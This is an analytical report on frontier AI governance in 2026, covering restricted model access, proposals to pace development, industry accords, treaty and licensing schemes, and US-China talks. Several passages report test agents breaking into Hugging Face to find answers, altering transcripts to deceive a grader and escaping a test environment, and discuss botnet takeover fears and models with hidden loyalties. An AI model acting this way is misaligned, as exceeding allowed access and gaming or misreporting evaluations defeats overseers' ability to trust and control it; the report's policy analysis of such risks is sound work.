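Anthropic chose the partners for its Claude Mythos preview and set the conditions for access. Each organisation it invited in early June had to meet its security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The new group included power, water, telecoms and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic didn't name the countries involved, but Mint, citing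 the Financial Times, lists them as Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight countries in Europe. NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Samsung and the payments network Swift also got access.

A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking and sensitive questions about biology. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, with fewer of these safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that after the government shutdown that month, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with Washington's approval. It also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a few vetted organisations.

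One argument for Glasswing is that the alternatives were worse. A general release in April would have helped attackers before anyone had repaired the flaws. Withholding the model from everyone would have left the flaws in place for the next developer's model to find. Handing everything to a government would have been risky because intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws for their own use. In 2017 criminals and foreign states used a stolen American exploit for one such flaw to attack computers around the world. Glasswing also helps people outside it. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer, including people in countries with no member organisation.

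Anthropic had no existing public procedure to follow. Engadget reports that President Trump was expected to sign an order creating a way for the government to pass on flaws found by AI before a model's release. Officials postponed the signing at the last minute because Trump and the technology industry objected.

Critics can answer that a tool for finding flaws is also a tool for attacking, so Anthropic was deciding who would have a strategic capability. No electorate or legislature had given it that task. The countries on the reported list are nearly all American allies or close partners, and none is in Africa or Latin America. A bank in Nairobi benefits from a safer Firefox, but it can't use Mythos to examine the software it wrote itself. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were investors in Anthropic as well as launch partners. Much of the world's computing runs on their products, which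 was a good reason to include them, but no outsider was responsible for checking Anthropic's reasons.

The lack of a mandate mattered less in April than it did later. Anthropic thought it had six to twelve months, and few legislatures could have designed an access scheme in that time. But an emergency justifies only temporary powers, and the company was still selecting members several versions later. The US government was by then involved through private objections and approvals, but this gave no say to other governments whose hospitals and banks were at risk.

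### From a petition to an accord

Restricting a finished model doesn't slow a company's work on the next one. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a worldwide agreement to pause or at least slow the development of frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports the company's warning that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight.

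On July 28, employees of several developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, in case that ever became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. A copy of the first day's list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, 267 of them withheld. Anthropic employed 533 of these signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Anthropic's large share fits its reputation, but more than half of the signers worked elsewhere. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the statement a few days later.

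The statement appeared in the same month as the OpenAI hack. OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's ability to exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the agents communicated through a shared software repository and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They did so because they believed some of the test answers were there, and they then altered the transcripts of their work to deceive the automated grader. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents of its own.

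By early September, both companies had paused some of their training. According to Fortune (2026), each had commercial reasons both to pause and to limit the pause. Each was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look like the more responsible company, but neither could slow down so much that customers left for a better model.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed on September 12. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up its own improvement that summer and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He uses "pacing" to mean making sure that companies take enough time to make models safe and that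 outsiders confirm it. It does not mean stopping training. He thinks that even one or two extra years, well used, would greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team continuing access like an employee's, so that it can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast unchecked progress may go.
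3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. The second step requires the cooperation of competitors and probably the government, because antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The third step requires China's participation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. The first step does not slow AI development by itself, because evaluators can only confirm that a company is keeping to a limit, and the limit has to come from the other two steps.

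Rivals responded within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed publicly. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right," without saying what his company would do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes an objection from the state-run China Daily that a safety framework without China "is not quite global".

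Six days after the essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They argued that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which made subscriptions less valuable. They also cited the July statement as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

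The plaintiffs would allow each company to slow down alone, which the July signers said competition made very hard, but would forbid the joint action that the signers thought could work. Altman had said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That is reasonable for admitting evaluators, which each company can do separately, but a shared limit on the pace of research looks much more like the agreement the plaintiffs describe.

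Some critics think the companies want the exemption for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative predicts a cartel, because established companies can afford heavy regulation and new ones often can't. A joint slowdown would protect whoever was ahead when it began, but it could also reduce the danger. Courts or regulators would have to find a way to allow the safety benefit without letting the leaders keep out competitors.

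On September 29 the White House offered a third arrangement, a one-page accord on what Trump now calls "super intelligence" that is neither a law nor a private agreement. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed it. They promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

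The accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the heads of Microsoft, AMD and other companies attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, so two companies could run very different checks and both comply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord brought Anthropic's first step closer to being an industry norm, but it didn't limit how fast any company develops AI.

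### Could the companies just stop?

Critics of the July petition had already made the objection that Sacks raised in September, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed this among the complaints about the petition.

Company leaders answer that whoever stops alone gives the lead to someone else. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each would be worse off holding back alone. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Yet Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found that executives and researchers increasingly doubted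 they could safely slow the race themselves.

The strength of this answer depends on the size of the company's lead. If a leader that is six months ahead stops, nobody trains a more capable model for up to six months, until a follower overtakes it. If the lead is two weeks, the delay is at most two weeks. A developer with a close domestic rival can therefore truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. A dominant developer could do much more good by stopping, so it has a weaker excuse for continuing.

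Stopping might also slow the followers down, since they would have less pressure to keep up and fewer new results to learn from. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that being ahead "accelerates the field", but he believes the benefits outweigh this drawback. A leading company can encourage other companies to adopt safety practices. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. This effect would presumably weaken if Anthropic stopped building leading models. But spreading safety practices does not limit the industry's speed, which Amodei himself now thinks is dangerous.

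The companies have also shown that competition leaves them some room to pause. Late in September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, according to Fortune. But a few weeks' pause after an accident costs much less than a year's, so it doesn't show that a long unilateral halt is commercially possible. In his newsletter *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has long studied the writings of technology executives, points to a less demanding test of sincerity. He observes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

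Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, finds this hard to assess because he sees no explanation of how the company would discover that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, took part. If Amodei would still oppose it, his objection goes beyond the difficulty of coordination.

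A company has many options between racing and stopping. It could publish in advance the test results that would make it halt, and let its evaluators announce when it had reached them. It could delay its most dangerous research, such as fully automated AI development, while continuing to sell existing models. It could also offer to slow down if named rivals did, although the antitrust suit makes such an offer legally risky. In November Amodei proposed legislation including independent testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, and said that Anthropic had begun to follow the framework voluntarily. The more of these steps a company takes, the easier it is to believe that only competition prevents it from going further.

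### What restrains a developer

Much of this leaves the public relying on a company's judgement, so it matters who can overrule the company. Anthropic has two unusual internal checks. Fortune's October 2026 article on its share structure describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but doing so would not reduce the founders' voting control. That control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

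Together these arrangements protect the company from investors who might want faster growth, but they do much less to protect anyone from the founders. The trust can change the board, and through it the management, but shareholders can't outvote the founders on most other matters, and the trust's powers can be amended. Neither arrangement gives a vote to Anthropic's customers or to the countries it leaves out of Glasswing.

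Formal control can also fail when a board tries to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, which it had the authority to do. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board was gone. Trustees who tried to stop a popular and very profitable project at Anthropic might meet the same resistance, since the company's value by then would give thousands of employees and shareholders a strong reason to oppose them.

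Outside evaluators are less exposed to that pressure, but they have little power. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. In his newsletter, he points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, which Amodei's comparison leaves out. An evaluator at Anthropic can report a problem but can't order anyone to fix it. Mowshowitz adds that the companies have not given evaluators all the access that "employee-like" implied, because they also want to protect trade secrets.

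The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine notes that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties aren't evidence of bias, and METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That gives Accenture an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy, which would disappear if a regulator paid for the work instead.

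The state is the only outside body that can make a developer stop, as the shutdown of Fable 5 in June showed. But a government may want the capability for itself. It could limit what a company sells to the public while asking for fewer limits on its own use. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about a government demand for fewer limits.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines the worst outcome, in which a small group in a company or government uses AI to seize power. AI workers might obey their leaders more reliably than human staff would, and someone might secretly train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve everybody. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that plans strategy, designs weapons and breaks into computers better than any human, leaving everyone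 who might resist them with weaker tools.

Withholding a model increases this danger even when the motive is good. A developer that keeps its best model from the public can still use it, and so can the officials it shares it with. A project preparing a pivotal act would need the same exclusive access as one preparing a coup, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart. Restriction makes misuse by criminals less likely but abuse by insiders more likely, so a developer that restricts a model needs outside checks more than one that releases it.

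Davidson and colleagues recommend rules forbidding AI systems from helping with a coup, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies so that no small group holds them alone. Glasswing gave well over a hundred organisations access to one such capability, the ability to find and exploit software flaws. But none of them has its own copy of the model, and Anthropic or the American government can still withdraw access.

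## The case for binding international institutions first

Supporters of binding institutions think that arrangements like Glasswing, which the strongest party can end at will, are bad for the leader as well as its partners. Their main theoretical argument comes from the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, who asks in *After Victory* (2001) why the winner of a great war would agree to limit its own power.

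### Why a leader might bind itself

The winner of a major war can dominate weaker states, abandon them or offer them a bargain. In the bargain Ikenberry describes, the leader accepts rules that restrain it, and weaker states accept an order that mostly suits the leader. The leader takes less now than it could by force, but it spends less on coercion and keeps rules it likes after it has become too weak to impose them. The weaker states gain some protection against domination and abandonment. Ikenberry's clearest example of success is the order that the United States built with its allies after 1945.

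An example with invented numbers shows when the leader benefits from binding rules. Suppose the leader and the other states have 100 points of benefits to divide in each of two decades. Without rules, the leader gets 80 points in the first decade, then 40 in the second if its lead has faded or 90 if it has grown. Each side also spends 10 points per decade on pressure or resistance. Under rules, the leader gets 60 points in each decade and neither side spends anything. The leader's net total is therefore 120 points with rules, compared with 100 without them if its lead fades and 150 if it grows.

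| Two-decade total | Leader | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, and the lead fades | 100 | 60 |
| No rules, and the lead grows | 150 | 10 |
| Rules from the start | 120 | 80 |

If the lead fades, rules make both sides better off. If it grows, they leave the leader 30 points worse off, so the leader should accept them only if it thinks the lead is at least 60 percent likely to fade. Different numbers would change that threshold, but a leader that expects to grow stronger will always need more persuading, and believers in the dominance doctrine expect an AI lead to grow.

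A growing lead also makes the leader's promise less believable. In the example, a leader that had grown stronger could break the rules after ten years and collect 80 points in the second decade instead of 60. Other states can foresee this, which is the commitment problem again. Ikenberry answers that institutions become hard to dismantle because governments and companies organise their work around them, and that democracies are open enough for outsiders to see a change of policy early. But that reliance on institutions takes years to develop, and a sudden jump in AI capability might not allow enough time. Much of the relevant work also happens inside private companies, where openness in government reveals little.

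The argument still has some force if AI power grows. A leader can't be certain that it will be the one to benefit, and it gains nothing from a more powerful system that it can't control. Weaker states have the most to lose from a growing lead, and they have the most bargaining power now, while the leader still needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. They should therefore want rules early, even if the leader doesn't. They need an institution that would still constrain the leader after its lead had grown.

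### What a closed coalition cannot inspect

In his reply to Amodei, Ryan argues that a coalition of democracies would lack verification and legitimacy, which any system for managing these risks needs. The coalition's inspectors could visit laboratories in California but not in Beijing, even though Amodei worries a great deal about what happens there. States that had no part in writing the rules would also have less reason to follow them. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits, but Ryan thinks many of them are among the most exposed to an engineered epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure is poorly defended.

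The point about verification is valid but limited, because wider membership doesn't by itself give inspectors access. China could join a universal body and still refuse its inspectors. Legitimacy matters less while a few companies in two countries build nearly all frontier models. It will matter more if large data centres spread, because someone will then have to inspect them in countries that have no obligations to the coalition.

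Ryan accepts that inspection is hard to agree on. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, ending about a decade of negotiation. Ryan concludes that work on verification for AI should begin early, in a United Nations process with the most exposed states at the centre. But the biological weapons negotiators had enough time, and they failed because the most powerful participant rejected the draft.

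Ryan also wants a body with wide membership to certify the most dangerous AI systems and restrict them where necessary. Other researchers have described in more detail what such a body might do, but they disagree about whether it should stop, license or take part in frontier development.

### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that might last for decades. It argues that the halt has to be global because, under a partial one, the next developer in line would continue and catch up. It estimates that a Chinese company would do so about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries would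 probably gain a couple of years.

The treaty would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they take. It would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The threshold for the ban is low, at about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

A limit on computing would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run at the limit would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the limit. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving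 cars. They say they dislike banning research but see no other way to keep the limit meaningful.

Checking compliance would start with chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, and governments would track new ones from the factory onward. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to data centres. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills and protect whistleblowers.

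An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and each country could independently verify the other's compliance. States that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to chips. Members would respond to violations with diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then any other means they had of disrupting the violator's work, which could come close to a preventive attack.

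The treaty would address the problem in Ikenberry's theory, that a lead can outgrow the rules, by stopping the lead from growing. But the drawbacks are serious, and Scher and colleagues concede many of them: lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and financial markets, a risk that inspections leak secrets, and the end of the American lead. China might object instead that the halt would preserve that lead, because people could keep using existing models, many of the best of them American, while no one could train new ones to match.

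They also accept that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair for anyone who expects AI to concentrate power so completely, but less persuasive to someone who expects several companies to stay roughly level.

An authoritarian state on the council creates a more practical difficulty. An engineer in California who reported a secret project could talk to a journalist and hire a lawyer, but one in Shenzhen would take a much greater risk. China would learn more from American whistleblowers than the United States would from Chinese ones, so Washington would have to rely more on spying and physical inspection of chips.

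The council might also become too powerful. Washington and Beijing could restrain each other, but nobody could restrain both if they agreed. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, but a council of two would have little legitimacy by Ryan's standard. The danger might be greatest when the halt ended. One condition they suggest for lifting the halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, and whoever ran that project could have the superintelligence that the treaty had kept from everyone else.

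The draft may already be too lenient. It mainly controls training, on the assumption that nobody has yet trained a system that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once such a system exists, governments must also control how people run it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Less than a year after they wrote this, Amodei reported that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement.

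### Licences and inspectors

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes letting frontier development continue under supervision. Companies planning a training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP would have to notify their government. As models became more dangerous, companies would also have to show in advance that a run was acceptably safe, and regulators could refuse permission, as they can for a rocket launch. Data centres would report how they use their chips. An auditor might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Independent testers would examine the finished model before its release.

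An International AI Agency would bring these national systems together. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and promotes nuclear power. The new agency would set standards, check compliance and help members benefit from AI. A separate agreement on chips would penalize states without a certified licensing system by barring them from importing the most advanced chips.

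Critics of comparing AI with nuclear energy say that governments don't agree on the danger, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will produce evidence about the danger and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. On software, Belfield's answer is that a finished model is easy to copy, but training one takes enormous data centres full of chips that few companies can make. Each of the sensitive items on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

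The chip penalty would work well against a state that imports all its chips. It would do much less to the United States, where Nvidia designs the chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle refuse to help make them, but both depend heavily on American protection. Licensing would therefore bind the leading state mainly through its own laws, which a later government could repeal. An agency that only inspects would at least have less power to abuse than one that builds AI or can forbid it everywhere.

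Belfield answers the objection that international institutions are slow by pointing to the IAEA's history. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it added more intrusive inspections over decades. Belfield expected a similar path for AI, starting from the network of government AI safety institutes and the international summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This answer works only if the institutions keep growing, and events since then have not followed that path. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that by 2025 both the British and American institutes had new names, and that the summit series had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action". Many who attended the 2025 summit thought it resembled a trade show.

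### A developer that many states own

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), by 29 researchers mostly based in Europe, proposes that mid-sized economies, or "bridge powers", build frontier models together, without the United States or China. Each of these countries can now either buy foreign AI and become dependent on it, or use less AI and fall behind.

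Seven months after they published, the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed what dependence means by giving allied governments no exemption. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* is about this order.

Countries that develop a model together can divide the largest expense, because the cost of training doesn't rise with the number of countries that later use the model. Abecassis and colleagues expect the price of a leading training run to rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the price of the computers it runs on to rise from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. The European Union plans five large sites with over 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. Partner countries might also attract researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI scientists come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

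It would still start far behind the United States, which in October 2025 had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips. The rest of the G7 group of rich democracies had about 79,000, or 7 percent as much. Abecassis and colleagues note that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got fairly close to the frontier with much less money than the leaders. They propose concentrating on AI reliable enough for industries that can't tolerate errors. That might be a good business without making the partners equal to the United States in a crisis. The figure of 87 researchers also includes people who left for California years ago and might not want to leave.

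This project would give other countries an alternative and so strengthen their position when asking the leader to bind itself, but it would not bind the leader directly. It would also add a competitor near the frontier, increasing the pressure to hurry unless the partners kept to safer kinds of AI. Joint ownership would make it harder for any one government to misuse the result, but the members would have to agree on budgets, sites and access while private competitors trained their next models.

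### The Call for Control

Governments have not yet built any of these institutions, but some asked for one in September 2026. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations on September 21. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore.

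The text calls for mandatory testing by companies before release, with a role for independent evaluators in judging the results. It also calls for governments to coordinate their standards and report serious incidents to one another. Most ambitiously, it calls for UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The Call doesn't create that institution, and it leaves the thresholds for governments to negotiate.

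The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief the same day. The brief covers AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that the panel said the Hugging Face break-in had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. The panel gives governments a common source of scientific advice, but it can't inspect a laboratory or stop a model.

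The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign the Call. The day after the launch, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron supported stronger oversight but also said that France meant to compete at the frontier. On September 23, the heads of leading AI companies came to the UN and asked for regulation. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity.

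Chesterman explains this pattern well. Writers on global AI governance keep describing what "we" should build, but the states and companies with the power to build it have little incentive to do so. The Call's list of supporters shows the same gap, since most signatories would gain a say over a technology that others make, while the US and Chinese governments would have to give something up.

Chesterman also thinks that major new institutions usually need a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second to the United Nations, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the IAEA. He allows exceptions, above all the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If he is right, the summer's escaped agents were not a big enough shock, and waiting for a bigger one is dangerous. It may still make sense to have a treaty text ready. Scher and colleagues want measures that leaders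 could adopt quickly once frightened enough, and they propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency.

Meanwhile, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). It also has its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which India has declined to join. If the United States and China each write standards for their partners, a universal agency will have to reconcile two systems before it can begin inspections.

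### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have done more with each other than either has done through the UN. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a formal government dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). They named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

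On November 10 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

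The biggest gap is the lack of an agreed threshold for using the channel. The Tribune compares it with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like. There is no such shared understanding of an AI incident. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

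The two tests give different results for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved nearly 700 agents. Triolo's would have required Washington to call Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have, since no hospital or power station stopped working. Yet a worried rival would most want this kind of early warning, which a government protecting its companies would be least willing to give.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single truck to destroy, but the second might not. Xinhua's account of what Xi said, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) repeats, uses the still vaguer phrase "under human control". Neither government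 has explained how the pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

In the same week, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments can evidently talk about accidents while they compete. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

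The arrangement might prevent a misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing, but it gives other countries no information. The Tribune warns that a dialogue about stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone, and advises India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two governments do it alone.

### Should domestic rules come first?

Some sceptics accept that AI may one day need a world body but think governments should act domestically first. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sees no path to global governance at present, because the United States and China have too many conflicts and existing institutions are weakening. Ball also objects on principle, arguing that each country should decide how to use AI within very wide limits, and that policing even those limits might require worldwide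 surveillance of AI use.

Ball wants the government to license several private bodies that set safety standards and audit developers. Developers would join voluntarily and in return be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. An audited company that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose this protection. A licensed body that ignored violations could lose its licence, which would remove the protection from all the companies it covered. Ball thinks private bodies would work across borders more easily than governments. If a brief opportunity for international cooperation arose, a country with a working system could take it.

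The worry about surveillance applies much more to a treaty that polices researchers and every small group of chips than to inspectors in a few dozen giant data centres. Ball has a better case on sequence. Triolo similarly argues that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, or it will have nothing to pass on through the incident channel. A licensing agency like Belfield's would also have to build on national regulators.

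But a government can work on domestic and international rules at the same time. It can require incident reports from its companies while its diplomats negotiate which reports to share. According to Fortune, the July statement by AI company employees asked for international coordination in building the tools to verify a slowdown. If one country perfects its rules alone, they may also suit its own companies too well for other countries to adopt. And the United States has been slow at home too. Its September accord with AI companies is voluntary and names no common auditor, so the country does not yet have the kind of national system Ball hoped it could export.

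## How long a lead lasts and what it can buy

Whether binding rules suit a leader depends largely on how long its lead will last. Nobody can know that in advance, but several researchers have measured how large the lead is now.

### Measuring the gap

The most common method of measuring a lead compares open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model on a scale combining many tests, then counts the days since the closed model came out. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

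A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. An earlier model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released better models. A follower therefore looks closest to the frontier on the day of its own release, which is also when it gets the most press coverage.

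Most other estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models fall between three and seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of the research group's own estimates. Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version limited to cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses hacking tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compared the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

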